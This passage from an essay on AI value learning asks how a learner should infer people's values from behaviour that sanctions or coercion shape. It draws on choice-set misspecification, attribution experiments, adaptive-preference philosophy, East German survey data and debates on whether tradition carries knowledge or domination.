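We can also describe failing to notice a sanction as a mistake about what someone could have done. Jeon and colleagues warned that a robot may get an implicit set of options wrong, and Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied the consequences in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their opening example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts. A shopper notices only the expensive one, which has flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

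The researchers tested the effect of such mistakes in simple simulated worlds, where a simulated person chose a path across a grid containing lava. The robot saw her path and inferred how much she minded lava and long trips, but it had the wrong list of the paths open to her. The researchers then measured how much worse it performed than a robot with the correct list.

Most mistakes did little harm, and the median loss was zero for every type. The worst results came when the robot's list included an ideal path the person didn't have and left out some paths she did have. The average loss was 2.06 in those cases, compared with 0.23 when the list wrongly included the ideal path but left nothing out. In one case, the person had only two terrible paths and chose the one with slightly less lava. That path was the longest on the robot's list and had the most lava, so the robot inferred that she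 preferred long paths with a lot of lava.

Freedman and colleagues don't apply this to threats, but the parade has the same structure. The worker will lose his job if he stays at home, but the learner thinks he could stay at home without penalty. If he dislikes parades, attending is the worse of the two options the learner thinks he has, so his choice looks like evidence that he likes them.

They suggest assuming that people have many options, because the worst errors came partly from leaving real options off the list. This would not help with the parade. Suppose the learner keeps "stay at home in peace" on its list and adds "stay at home and lose the job", with a value of −4. The ratio for attending is still about 2.7, because the learner already assigns a low probability to people choosing to lose their jobs. The error comes from the peaceful option, which the learner has to remove. It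 therefore needs information about which options people lacked, and this is hard to get from watching what they chose.

### When people copy each other

The claim that 24 coerced acts equal one free act assumes that each act is a separate piece of evidence. Jeon and colleagues make the same assumption when they combine observations by multiplying their probabilities. They state explicitly that, once we know what the person wants, one observation must not make another more or less likely.

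Norms regularly violate this independence condition. Suppose all ten houses on a street fly a flag, with no penalty for not flying one. If each household decided independently, the combined ratio would be 2.72 to the tenth power, or about 22,000 to 1 that the street likes flags. But if the first household liked flags and the other nine copied it without thinking, the ten flags provide only as much evidence as one, and the ratio is 2.72. Conventions in Leibo and colleagues' sense involve a lot of such copying.

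Because people copy one another, a learner should be cautious about inferring values from any norm, enforced or not. Copying is especially troublesome under coercion, where each act is weak evidence and the learner may hope to compensate by collecting many acts. If a thousand workers attend because each expects the others to, or because they all fear the same foreman, counting them separately can turn a slight error about the foreman into near certainty about the workers. The learner should therefore look for acts with different causes, such as attendance under different foremen, before it looks for more acts.

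### What punishment reveals about the punisher

A sanction makes obedience weaker evidence of what the people who obey value, but imposing the sanction is itself evidence about the people who do it. Jeon and colleagues treat punishing a robot as a choice like any other. They infer that the person expected the robot to do better than it did, because people tend to reward and punish relative to their expectations.

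A foreman who sacks a worker for missing the parade also had a choice, since he could have pretended not to notice. Suppose he loses 2 by sacking a good worker. The formula still applies, but his loss counts against acting, whereas the worker's sanction counted in favour of it. The sacking then has a ratio of 5.7 between a foreman who wants the norm enforced (+1) and one who would rather not enforce it (−1). If he lost nothing by sacking people, the ratio would be 2.7. A punishment is therefore better evidence of the punisher's values when it requires a sacrifice from him. A dictator who pays his police with other people's taxes reveals less about his own priorities than a villager who gives up a friendship to punish someone.

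But the foreman may also be under threat. If his superiors would impose a penalty of 4 on him for being lenient, the ratio falls to 1.3, and the learner has to discount his enforcement much as it discounted the workers' attendance. It could try to trace the threats up to someone who punishes without being threatened, but a place like the stone-painting village has no such person.

Even when people freely choose to enforce a norm, their enforcement is evidence only about their own values. Slave owners spent heavily on catching people who escaped, which is strong evidence that the owners valued slavery but no evidence that the enslaved did. Enforcement reveals the values of the people a norm binds only when they are also the enforcers, as when taxpayers vote for tax enforcement. A learner should therefore record whose values each piece of evidence concerns, rather than combine all the evidence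 into a single estimate of what "people" want.

### How people judge assigned opinions

People make the same kind of inference when they judge someone who spoke under orders. Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, asked 51 students at Duke University to read a short exam essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba and estimate the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him). Some students learned that the writer had been free to take either side, and others that the exam question had dictated the side.

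| Who chose the side | Estimate after an essay for Castro | Estimate after an essay against Castro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| The instructor | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

Assigning the essays only halved the gap between the two estimates. If the students had given no weight to assigned essays, the estimates in the bottom row would have been about the same. A second experiment used a debating team, where people often argue for positions they don't hold, and the gap fell by a similar proportion, from 34.8 to 17.6. Having some of the students first write an assigned speech themselves made no systematic difference. In a third experiment, with recorded speeches about racial segregation, assigning the position also cut the gap by roughly half.

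In the second experiment, some debaters also mildly defied instructions to argue against Castro by giving speeches that hedged between the two sides. In the compliance formula, disobeying an order is much stronger evidence than obeying one. Yet students rated these debaters at about 40 on the scale, no more favourable to Castro than debaters who had argued for him as instructed. Hedging is only a partial refusal, but the students seem to have given too little weight to the pressure here as well.

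Jones and Harris concluded that people take account of constraints but perhaps not as much as they should. However, it isn't obvious that an assigned essay gives no evidence of its writer's views. In *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, Jennings (2010) derived two conditions that must hold for it to give none. The instructor must assign sides without regard to what the writers think, and the assignment must compel writers equally, whether or not they agree with their side.

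The condition about equal pressure is doubtful. Walker and colleagues cite an experiment in which fewer than 70 percent of students complied when asked to write in favour of a controversial school policy. Suppose half of such a group liked the policy (+1) and half disliked it (−1). Compliance of about 70 percent would then imply a sanction of about 1, and a compliant essay would be 1.76 times as likely to come from a student who liked the policy as from one who disliked it. Giving assigned essays about half the weight of free ones would therefore be close to correct.

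This defence has a weakness. Jennings reports that when people read essays that other participants had actually written under instruction, their estimates of the writers' attitudes were closer to the position in the essay than to the attitudes the writers reported. His own model, in which readers reason correctly from their assumptions, fitted the original results and some new ones, so he suggests studying the assumptions rather than the reasoning. People may reason fairly well but underestimate the pressure, as a learner does when it sets *s* too low.

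Repetition may make the mistake worse. In a follow-up summarised by Carleton College, students judged a writer's views after each of two assigned essays. They rated the writer's support for Castro at 4.24 on a scale from 1 to 7 after one essay in favour of him, and at 5.26 after a second. A second essay against Castro didn't lower the estimate, but it had started at 1.18 and had almost no room to fall.

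### Whether language models make the same mistake

Language models learn from text by people who discount coerced behavior too little, so they might well do the same. Researchers don't yet seem to have tested this directly by showing a model an essay whose position was assigned and asking what the writer believes. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) mentions Jones and Harris's design but uses a different one, which asks the model to explain a controversial action either as the person who did it or as an observer.

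*Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) describes a discrepancy in how AI agents explain failures. It resembles a human tendency to blame circumstances for one's own failures and character for other people's. A value learner is always an observer, so this tendency would lead it to underestimate how much sanctions affect behavior. The finding gives some reason for concern, but it may not apply to inferring citizens' values from their participation in a parade, which is a different task from explaining a colleague's failure.

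In another experiment, described in *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write essays for or against Vladimir Putin and then give its own view of him. They ordered some essays outright. For others, they said the model could choose freely but that one side would be more useful to them. The model's stated view moved towards whatever it had written, and Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025) reports that it moved further when the model had the illusion of choice. So whether writing is presented as free or ordered affects what at least one model says about its own views. This doesn't establish that the model would give the right weight to what someone else wrote under orders.

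The results of repeating the Castro experiment on a current model would be hard to interpret. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) points out that models' training data contain detailed descriptions of classic psychology experiments, including the expected results. A model might therefore recognise the essay and give the textbook answer even if it does not discount coerced opinions elsewhere. A better test would use an unfamiliar norm, hold the compliance rate fixed and vary only the stated penalty. If the model discounts correctly, its estimate of how much people value the norm should fall as the penalty rises.

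## When coercion changes what people want

People who grow up under a sanction may come to endorse the norm it enforces. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman imagined a woman whose upbringing taught her to want to obey her husband to an oppressive degree. In the version retold in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011), she strongly prefers not to wash the dishes but wishes she didn't have such disobedient preferences.

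Suppose coercion has made a wife want to obey her husband, and the penalties for disobedient wives are about to end. She would go on obeying, and might well vote in a secret ballot to keep the penalties, so in her case the norm is not coercion-sustained. She isn't falsifying her preferences either, so she would give the same answer in an anonymous survey as she gives her husband.

A learner that overlooks such changes can also misjudge the sanction. In an invented example, workers in one town disliked parades (*v* = −1) but attended under a sanction of 4. The same sanction still applies to their children, who grew up marching and like parades (*v* = +1). The learner compares the children with workers in a neighbouring town, who dislike parades and face no penalty. The log-odds of attending are 5 in the first town and −1 in the second, and the learner attributes the whole difference to the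 sanction, which it estimates at 6. If the penalty ended, the learner would predict that 27 percent of the children would attend, when 73 percent actually would.

The learner could correct its forecast after seeing the turnout. It would still have to decide whether to treat the children's enthusiasm like any other, and it couldn't decide that from attendance records.

### The fox and the grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that people have fitted to their lack of options. His model is the fable of a hungry fox who can't reach some grapes, decides they are sour and stops wanting them. In the book version of *Sour grapes*, Elster argues that the fox's preference can hardly justify keeping the grapes from him, since he thinks them sour only because he is convinced he will never get them.

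Elster (1982), in *Sour grapes*, distinguishes this from several similar processes, including learning. He discusses a case from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that a farm labourer's reluctance to move to the city need not be permanent, because people's preferences about where to live usually come from past experience. Suppose the labourer moves and comes to prefer the city. If he has learned what city life is like, going back to the farm wouldn't by itself restore his old preference. If he has just resigned himself to wherever he lives, he would prefer the farm again soon after returning. Elster would give more weight to the preferences of someone who has learned about both lives, because preferences that just follow a man's location don't help decide where he should live. Elster admits that reversibility is an imperfect sign, since addictions are also hard to reverse but aren't a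 form of learning.

People can also change their wants on purpose, as the Stoics and Buddhists advised. Elster calls this character planning and doesn't object to it. A man whose marriage is less than perfect might deliberately learn to appreciate his wife's good points, whereas a man with adaptive preferences is more likely to dwell on the defects of the women who turned him down. For Elster, the main difference is that character planning is intentional, while adaptation happens unconsciously. Colburn points out that hunger and tiredness also arise without conscious planning, so an unconscious origin can't be what makes a preference suspect. He thinks the problem is covert influence, where the person is necessarily unaware of what explains her preference. The fox could hardly go on believing that the grapes were sour if he knew that he believed it only because they were out of reach.

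Ordinary upbringing is harder to separate from adaptation. All children acquire wants they didn't choose, including the wish to be honest. Elster's term applies only when wants shrink to match what is available. If the wife in Friedman's example had learned obedience from her parents while every other kind of life was open to her, we might object to the teaching, but her preference for obedience wouldn't be sour grapes.

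### How the preference was formed

One way to decide whether her endorsement counts is to look at how she came to have it. Elster proposes testing whether she is free to do otherwise. If she wants to obey and knows she is free to obey or not, a lack of options can't explain her preference. A wife who could disobey and keep her home, income and children would pass. If she would lose all three, the test is inconclusive, since she might have wanted to obey anyway. Elster adds that people who want many things they can't have probably don't have adaptive preferences in general, so the wife's dislike of washing dishes is slight evidence for taking her other wants at face value.

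For cases where this doesn't settle the question, Elster tentatively suggests a condition on how preferences may change. When a person's options change, she should not reverse a strict preference between any two options, though she may become indifferent between them or stop being indifferent. If the fox used to prefer raspberries to strawberries, he has no reason to reverse that preference when he gives up on grapes.

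Suppose that at twelve the wife would rather have been a nurse than a housewife, and that she came to prefer being a housewife after her parents ruled out nursing school. This reversal would violate Elster's condition. But many people change their minds about nursing between twelve and forty, and the condition can't distinguish those whose preferences changed as they matured from those who gave up on something they couldn't have. To apply the condition, a learner also needs to know how she ranked the options in both periods and which ones were open to her in each, and an AI assistant that first meets her at forty lacks this information.

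The philosopher John Christman also looks to the past. His test is roughly whether she would have resisted the process that gave her the preference if she had been paying attention to it and thinking clearly. This improves on asking whether she approves of her preference now. In Friedman's case, the wife's considered wish is to be more obedient, so a theory that always favored considered wishes would imply that she should suppress her dislike of the dishes. But her upbringing probably also gave her the standards by which she would have judged it. A learner applying Christman's test would need to know what happened in her childhood and how she would have reacted if she had been thinking clearly, and she may not know either of these herself.

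Elster concedes that he has no criterion for autonomous wants. He can list many processes that make a want less autonomous, but he can't say with any confidence that the remaining wants are autonomous. Colburn finds this approach circular, because we need to know what autonomy is before we can say why those processes damage it. A programmer who gave an AI Elster's list would be giving it signs that a want may lack autonomy, but no definition of autonomy.

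### Whether the preference is good for her

Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* distinguishes Elster's complaint about autonomy from an objection by Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Their capability approach judges people's lives by what they are actually able to do and be. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, on this approach, the worry about adaptation is that people can be more satisfied than their circumstances warrant. Nussbaum responds by listing capabilities, such as being able to live in good health and to get an education, that everyone should have even if they are content without them.

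Serene Khader, another philosopher, also uses a standard of flourishing but applies it more cautiously. A preference worries her if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, it arose in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and the person would probably give it up in better conditions. She wants aid workers to respond to such a preference by talking to the person, who may have reasons for it that the workers haven't noticed.

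Under this standard, it matters what the wife's obedience involves. If she washes the dishes and lets her husband choose the television programmes, her life may still be a good one. If she gives up food so that he can eat more, or won't see a doctor without his permission, her contentment doesn't make up for her poor health. The test is easier to apply than Elster's or Christman's because a learner could find out whether she is malnourished without a record of her childhood.

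However, the learner would also need a list of what a good life contains, which is part of what it was supposed to infer. It could take the list from the society around her, but people there may all have been taught that a good wife eats last. The alternative is a list from outside that society, and she is entitled to ask who wrote it.

### Whether a power produced its own support

According to *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac, 2022), the philosopher Bernard Williams thought that a state must first provide order and safety. A tyrant can provide order by terrorising people, so Williams also required a state to offer each of its subjects an acceptable justification of its power. But subjects may accept a bad justification. *The Basic Legitimation Demand* (2015) quotes Williams's remark that people can be "drilled by coercive power into accepting its exercise". He therefore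 added the critical theory principle, under which people's acceptance of a coercive power's justification doesn't count if that power produced their acceptance. For example, a government can't justify its rule by the approval of citizens it has indoctrinated through its schools and television.

Newey's test, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, is whether the ruled would still have accepted their rulers if they had not been subject to force. A learner could apply the same test to the wife, but it would have to know what she would think of husbands' authority if nobody had ever enforced it, and she may never have met anyone who grew up without it.

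It would also have to decide which power to examine. If the power is her husband's alone, her acceptance counts, because he didn't bring her up. If it is the authority of husbands in general, her acceptance doesn't count, because her parents were enforcing that authority when they punished her for answering back. Aytac confines Williams's later argument to state power but notes that an earlier version, in Williams's book *Truth and Truthfulness*, seems to have a much broader scope. In that version, if the person herself discovers that she accepts a moral claim solely because someone's power made her accept it, she has no reason to go on accepting it.

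We can restate the principle as a likelihood ratio, again with invented numbers. Suppose that 95 percent of the girls who would have come to favour wifely obedience after a freer upbringing also favour it after a strict one, and that 90 percent of the girls who would not have favoured it after a freer upbringing do so after a strict one. A strictly raised woman's approval then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06, which raises the probability that she would have favoured obedience after a freer upbringing from 50 to 51 percent. Her approval is therefore weak evidence of what she would have wanted after a different childhood, but if it is sincere, it is about the best evidence there is of what she wants now. The designer has to choose which of these two preferences the learner should estimate.

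The calculation would give much the same result for honesty, since nearly all children who are brought up to value honesty probably come to value it. A learner that discounted every want with this kind of history would have very few wants left to infer values from. Williams's principle is narrower. It concerns only acceptance that a power has produced and then uses to justify itself, and parents who teach a child not to lie usually aren't doing it to stay in charge.

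Aytac argues that the principle is still too broad for Williams's own purposes. As a political realist, Williams wanted to derive political standards from the nature of politics and not from prior moral theory, and his basic distinction was between political rule and domination. Some people may accept a state because its power over others has become part of their identity, such as a man who supports his government mainly because he is proud of its empire. The state's power has produced his support, so the principle disqualifies that support, but the state coerces the colonies and not him. Aytac concludes that the principle tests how people form beliefs and doesn't reliably detect domination, and that Williams's theory needs a version that picks out only domination.

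A value learner doesn't have to be a political realist, so it can tolerate the tension in Williams's theory. But if it used the principle to detect coercion, it would make the same mistake of classifying the proud imperialist as a victim.

### Bargains and traps

Applying any of these tests can insult the people it is meant to protect. The philosopher Uma Narayan objects to treating women in restrictive communities as either prisoners of patriarchy or its dupes. In her account, many of them know well what they lose and gain from a custom, and they accept all of it because they can't choose each part separately. Khader likewise stresses that people can bargain intelligently under bad conditions, and that a preference that looks self-destructive may reflect the best deal available.

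Suppose the wife values marriage at +5, obedience at −2 and living alone at 0. An obedient marriage is worth 3 to her, so she chooses it and defends it against critics. A learner that has never seen her offered a marriage without obedience can't tell whether she values marriage at 5 and obedience at −2, or marriage at 1 and obedience at +2. If it takes her choice as approval of obedience, it may be wrong. But if it dismisses her choice as the result of brainwashing, it throws away good evidence that she values being married, and it gives her views less weight because other people already ignore them.

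This is the most practical of the objections, since it suggests that the learner should ask her about each part of the bundle separately and find out which alternatives she had. The wife in Friedman's example remains a hard case, because she wishes she minded obedience less, but there may be fewer women like her than an outsider would guess.

The philosophers Joseph Heath and Michael Rosen criticise explanations based on false consciousness, the idea that oppressed people put up with their situation because they have absorbed beliefs that serve their oppressors. Heath argues that many of these people are not confused but stuck in a collective action problem. A mother may teach her daughter to obey because other families won't accept a disobedient bride. She could dislike the rule and still be right that her daughter will suffer for breaking it. The villagers who paint stones are in the same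 position, and we can explain why they paint without assuming that they have come to love it.

Rosen wants to know what mechanism would lead a society to produce the beliefs that keep it going. Their usefulness to the rulers isn't enough to explain them. Elster makes a similar point against the political theorist Steven Lukes, who described shaping other people's desires as the supreme exercise of power. Elster doubts that rulers can usually do this deliberately. It suits them if their subjects are content with little, but he thinks the subjects become content because constant frustration is intolerable to them.

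Elster's mechanism answers Rosen's question for the fox, but it doesn't explain the wife very well. Her parents began teaching her obedience long before she could have been frustrated by the lack of a career. Her case needs a different mechanism, such as years of praise and punishment, and a learner would need evidence of that. It shouldn't infer that a preference is corrupted merely because it suits someone powerful. If Heath's explanation is right, opinions and behaviour should change fairly quickly once the penalties have ended and everyone knows it, whereas if people's wants have changed, those wants should recover much more slowly.

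### East Germans after reunification

Germany's division provides some evidence on how long such changes can last. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) used it as a natural experiment in *Good-Bye Lenin (Or Not?)*. Bargaining among the Allies and the positions of their armies determined the border, and average incomes on the two sides had been almost identical before the war. East Germans then lived under communism for 45 years, until reunification in 1990 gave them the West's political and economic system.

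The economists used a large household survey from 1997 and 2002, in which interviewers asked who should be responsible for people's financial security in unemployment, illness and old age, and for the financial security of families and people needing care. According to the 2006 version of the article, East Germans in 1997 were between 14.5 and 17 percentage points more likely than West Germans to answer that the state should be wholly or mostly responsible. These figures allow for income, education, occupation and other differences, so the gap isn't just because East Germans were poorer and had more to gain from state support.

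The gap was wider among people who had lived under communism for longer. Depending on the question, it was 3 to 11 points for those born after 1975 and 21 to 49 points for those born in 1930 or earlier. By 2002, the overall gap had shrunk by 2.3 to 6.9 points. About two-thirds of this came from individuals changing their minds and the rest from younger people replacing older ones. If the gap had kept closing at the same rate, it would have disappeared about 20 to 40 years (one to two generations) after reunification.

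The gap hasn't kept closing at that rate. When interviewers repeated the questions in 2017, East Germans were still more favourable to the state than West Germans were, and in four of the five areas the gap had not narrowed significantly since 2002.

Selective migration might explain part of the gap. About three million people left the East before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who disliked state control may have been the most eager to leave. But Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln point out that if migration were the whole explanation, individual East Germans would have kept their views after reunification, and many didn't.

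The results are good evidence that wants formed under a coercive regime can outlast it by decades, though they are weaker evidence that the coercion itself formed those wants. Propaganda in schools and the press is one possible cause, but people may also have got used to state provision or found that some of it worked well.

This doesn't mean a learner should discount what East Germans say about welfare. West Germans also grew up under a system that shaped their views, and the survey measures only the difference between the two groups. By 1997, East Germans were free to reject state provision and to say so, so there is a good case that they pass Elster's test. They had also lived under both systems, and Elster would give extra weight to people who have experienced both sides of a question. On that principle, a learner should perhaps give their opinion more weight than a West German's.

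### Aligning AI with wants that change

Gabriel (2020) discusses adaptive preferences in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, which compares six things an AI could align with: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Adaptation is one reason he rejects revealed preferences. He quotes Sen's observation that someone who has had a life of misfortune "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than someone more fortunate. An AI that served only observed preferences could therefore act on data that reflect entrenched discrimination.

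Informed preferences are what a person would want if she were rational and had the relevant information. Aligning AI with these preferences would help a fox who was merely wrong about the grapes, but it might not help Friedman's wife, who could be fully informed about marriage and still want to obey. Gabriel acknowledges that correcting preferences in this way would no longer be strictly empirical, and that rational, fully informed people can still have aims that harm themselves. Aligning AI with people's interests would deal with some of those cases, but it requires an account of well-being, as Nussbaum's approach does. Gabriel favours principles that people with different moral beliefs could regard as fair, and he argues that no amount of human data can supply those principles without moral judgement.

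Gabriel's discussion mostly concerns preferences that people already have when the AI arrives. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) is more about what happens to those preferences afterwards. Kanwal and Tran cite research suggesting that people's preferences change with age, circumstances and experience, and that even the way someone asks a question can change the answer. They also note feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes preferences about work, care and obedience. Since an AI that people use every day will inevitably affect what they want, they treat alignment as the problem of controlling that influence. They argue that changes in people's values should be coherent, well grounded in facts, free of manipulation and endorsed on reflection, and should leave people with more power over their lives.

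Reflective endorsement is reasonable to require, but the wife in Friedman's example already meets that requirement. If an assistant helps her become more obedient, she will think it over and say she is pleased with the change, but she may come to want something else, and be pleased with that instead, if the assistant introduces her to women who live differently.

Elster described the same difficulty on a larger scale, using the Industrial Revolution. Suppose people were content before it, and afterwards had more but wanted more still, so were less satisfied overall. They would have voted against the change beforehand and against reversing it afterwards. An AI that considers only how people rank the two ways of life cannot choose between the earlier and later rankings. An AI that adds up satisfaction will keep people as they were. Elster finds this unacceptable, because if satisfaction were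 all that mattered, we could solve social problems with tranquillisers. He thinks that gaining wants of one's own can be worth some frustration.

Elster also mentions the gentler approach of letting people try new ways of living without committing themselves. The wife could take a job for three months and then decide whether to keep it. Her decision would give a learner much better evidence than her present opinion, provided her husband really would take her back on the old terms. But Elster thinks that people who kept switching between two lives would have less character, even though they would be better informed.

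## Whether tradition carries knowledge or domination

An old norm may benefit people even if none of them knows why. If they follow it under threat, an AI that discounts coerced norms could discard something they need. Defenders of tradition think many norms have such unrecognized benefits, while their critics think norms more often last because they suit whoever enforces them. The argument for a discount assumes that the AI can tell norms people endorse from norms they merely put up with. Even if it can, a norm people merely put up with could still be worth keeping.

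### Knowledge that nobody holds

The politician Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of tradition in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). He thought that each person's stock of reason is small, and that people do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations and of ages". The French revolutionaries were abolishing institutions because they saw no good reason for them. Burke argued that an institution that had lasted for centuries had survived trials no living person remembered, so failing to see its purpose was weak evidence that it had none. He didn't oppose all change, and he drafted a plan to regulate the slave trade and eventually end it.

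In *Notes on the Evolution of Systems of Rules of Conduct* (1967), the economist Friedrich Hayek described how such knowledge could build up. Different groups follow different rules, and the rules of the more successful groups spread, whether or not anyone understands them. Suppose two villages farm similar land, and the people in one leave each field unplanted every third year because they believe a spirit rests there. Their soil stays fertile while their neighbours' soil wears out. After a few generations, most farmers in the valley may share the belief and follow the rule.

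The anthropologist Joseph Henrich's best-known example, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), is bitter cassava, a root that releases cyanide. Tukanoan people in the Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, separate out the liquid, and leave the solids for a couple of days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, so a cook who experimented might decide the other steps were a waste of time. But the remaining cyanide can damage her family's health over many years, and by then she would have little reason to blame her cooking. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example. Many cultures that depend on maize soak it in an alkaline solution, often without knowing that this prevents long-term harm to health.

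A cook who spends all day grating cassava presumably values her family's health rather than the grating itself, and the custom is evidence of how to protect that health. A learner can therefore discount her obedience as evidence of her values and still treat the custom as possible evidence about cyanide in cassava. But it would be wrong to conclude that nobody would lose anything by dropping the custom.

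Neither custom needs much punishment to survive, since children can copy their parents, so the examples support caution about abandoning traditions in general more than trust in coerced ones. Hayek himself had a reason to trust coerced norms less. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he preferred rules that people mostly follow voluntarily, partly because individuals can then break a rule when it seems worthwhile, and others can learn from the result. If the village flogs anyone who plants a field in its third year, its farmers will never learn how a third-year crop would turn out.

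### Punishment that people want

Other defenders of tradition argue that groups often need punishment to get the cooperation their members want. The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested this in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000). In a typical public goods game, four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group receives 1.6 tokens in total but the contributor gets back only 0.4. If everyone contributes everything, each player finishes with 32 tokens, but any one player would finish with more by keeping his own tokens while the others contributed theirs.

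Contributions fell over repeated rounds when players couldn't punish each other. When they could pay to reduce another player's earnings, they mostly punished people who contributed little, and contributions rose. *Punish and Voice* compares punishment and messages in the same kind of game and finds that punishment increases cooperation when people combine it with a signal about the norm. Fines may work partly because people learn from them what others expect.

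The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found similar arrangements outside the laboratory. One case in *Governing the Commons* (1990) was the fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where fishermen had been overfishing and fighting over the best spots. Over about ten years, they developed a system that assigned spots at random and made boats switch regularly. They dealt with violators in the coffee house, through social pressure and occasional threats of violence. Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann (2016) suggest that this ability to negotiate rules was a major cause of the move from small societies to large ones, because good rules can make it in people's interest to cooperate even with strangers.

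The Alanya fishermen would probably vote to keep their threats, so their rule isn't coercion-sustained under the two tests. The evidence from Ostrom and from Fehr and Gächter therefore counts against a crude learner that treats every sanction as a sign of coercion, not against the discount itself.

A harder case combines sanctions with ignorance. Suppose elders scold anyone who cooks maize without soaking it, and the younger villagers are tired of the work and see no benefit in it. They would stop if the scolding ended, and they would vote to end it. The norm passes both tests for being coercion-sustained, and the discount correctly lowers the learner's confidence that the villagers value soaking. But they would become ill if the learner helped them abandon soaking.

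### Whether a sanction marks a norm as important

A defender of tradition could go further and treat the scolding as evidence that the norm matters. Punishing people takes effort and makes enemies, so a group that keeps doing it presumably has a reason. On this argument, a learner that observes a sanction should treat the norm as more likely to matter, even if it treats willing obedience as less likely.

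Suppose, with invented numbers, that a village enforces 80 percent of the rules its people need and 20 percent of the rules they don't need. A sanction then has a likelihood ratio of four, so it raises the probability that a rule is needed from 50 to 80 percent. Now a chief takes over and starts to enforce half of the unneeded rules that nobody was enforcing, because they benefit him. The village now enforces 60 percent of the rules it doesn't need, so the ratio drops to 1.33 and a sanction raises the probability from 50 to only 57 percent.

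People may also punish for no particular reason. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that much enforcement happens simply because familiar behaviour makes people feel good and friendly, while unfamiliar behaviour makes them feel bad and unfriendly. It cites experiments in which people put in a happy mood by unrelated videos donated more and punished less than people put in an angry mood. A villager who gets cold looks for wearing a strange hat may have broken no rule that anyone needs. This explanation is more convincing for cold looks than for punishments that people plan and make sacrifices to carry out.

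A learner also cannot judge a norm's importance by the severity of its sanctions alone. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* notes that societies differ substantially in their rules about how to punish. A public scolding might be routine in one society and a disgrace in another. The learner would need to compare a sanction with others in the same society, and would still have to find out for whom the norm was important.

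### Rules that suit the enforcers

Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017), in *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules*, argue that the content of rules depends largely on who can enforce them. They assume that people can roughly tell how others' behaviour affects them, prefer behaviour that benefits them, and use punishment, reputation or deception to encourage it. Some people can do this more effectively than others, so Singh and colleagues expect a group's rules to favour its powerful members.

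Boyd and Richerson's models, in which punishment can stabilise any rule, assume that benefiting from a rule doesn't motivate people to punish those who break it, and that punishing is equally burdensome for everyone. Singh and colleagues reject both assumptions. If the chief of the stone-painting village owned the only paint shop, he would have a good reason to enforce stone-painting rather than singing.

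Some of their evidence is about households. An ethnographer in Madagascar recorded 39 rules of authority, most of which governed how wives and children should treat the father. They could not eat before him, tap him on the shoulder or bring a legal case against him, even if he was in the wrong. People believed that anyone who ate first would die young. It's hard to see what hidden knowledge these rules could contain, though a defender of tradition might say that clear authority prevents quarrels.

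A comparison among the Kachin of highland Burma is more informative. In some networks of villages, families had equal rank, headmen received no tribute, and compensation for an offence didn't depend on the victim's status. In others, a chief ruled, and villagers unrelated to him had to give him an upper hind leg of every four-footed animal they killed. Offences against high-ranking people also required more compensation there. These differences are much as the theory predicts, although Singh and colleagues accept that rules can also change who has power.

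Their theory also weakens Hayek's account of how good rules spread, because rulers can refuse to adopt rules that would help everyone else. Singh and colleagues cite an argument that Tsar Nicholas I of Russia and Emperor Franz Joseph I of Austria blocked factories and railways because they feared that peasants who gathered in cities would organise against them. Harmful rules can also spread by imitation. After Reconstruction, legislatures in the American South borrowed segregation laws from one another and added to them.

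Most of these cases illustrate the theory but don't measure what share of all rules it explains. Singh and colleagues accept that competition between groups also spreads some useful practices, and Glowacki's *The emergence of locally adaptive institutions* describes institutions that help people resolve conflicts and share resources. Singh and colleagues also think self-interest can produce good rules when power is evenly spread, as at Alanya, or when the powerful share everyone else's interests. Because self-interest can produce both cooperative and exploitative rules, a learner that discovers a selfish motive behind a rule still has to find out whether the enforcer's interests conflict with those of the people he controls.

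### How slaveholding societies reasoned about slavery

Slavery lasted for centuries in many civilisations, and people who benefited from it wrote down their reasons for keeping it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has studied how those reasons failed. One of her examples is John Newton, a slave trader who later wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace". The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* recounts that he was deeply religious and had no moral scruples about the trade. He looked back on it with horror only later in life, when abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously.

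Anderson argues that abstract principles did little to correct such views. White abolitionists appealed to the Golden Rule and to human equality before God, but they and slavery's defenders disagreed about how these principles applied to slavery. Asking slaveholders to imagine changing places with the people they enslaved failed for similar reasons. Some defenders argued that slavery benefited enslaved people. The Prindle Institute, which interviewed Anderson for a podcast, lists the writer George Fitzhugh's claim that slaves in the South were better off. Their argument resembles the defence of soaking maize, since both appeal to a benefit that the people following the rule can't see.

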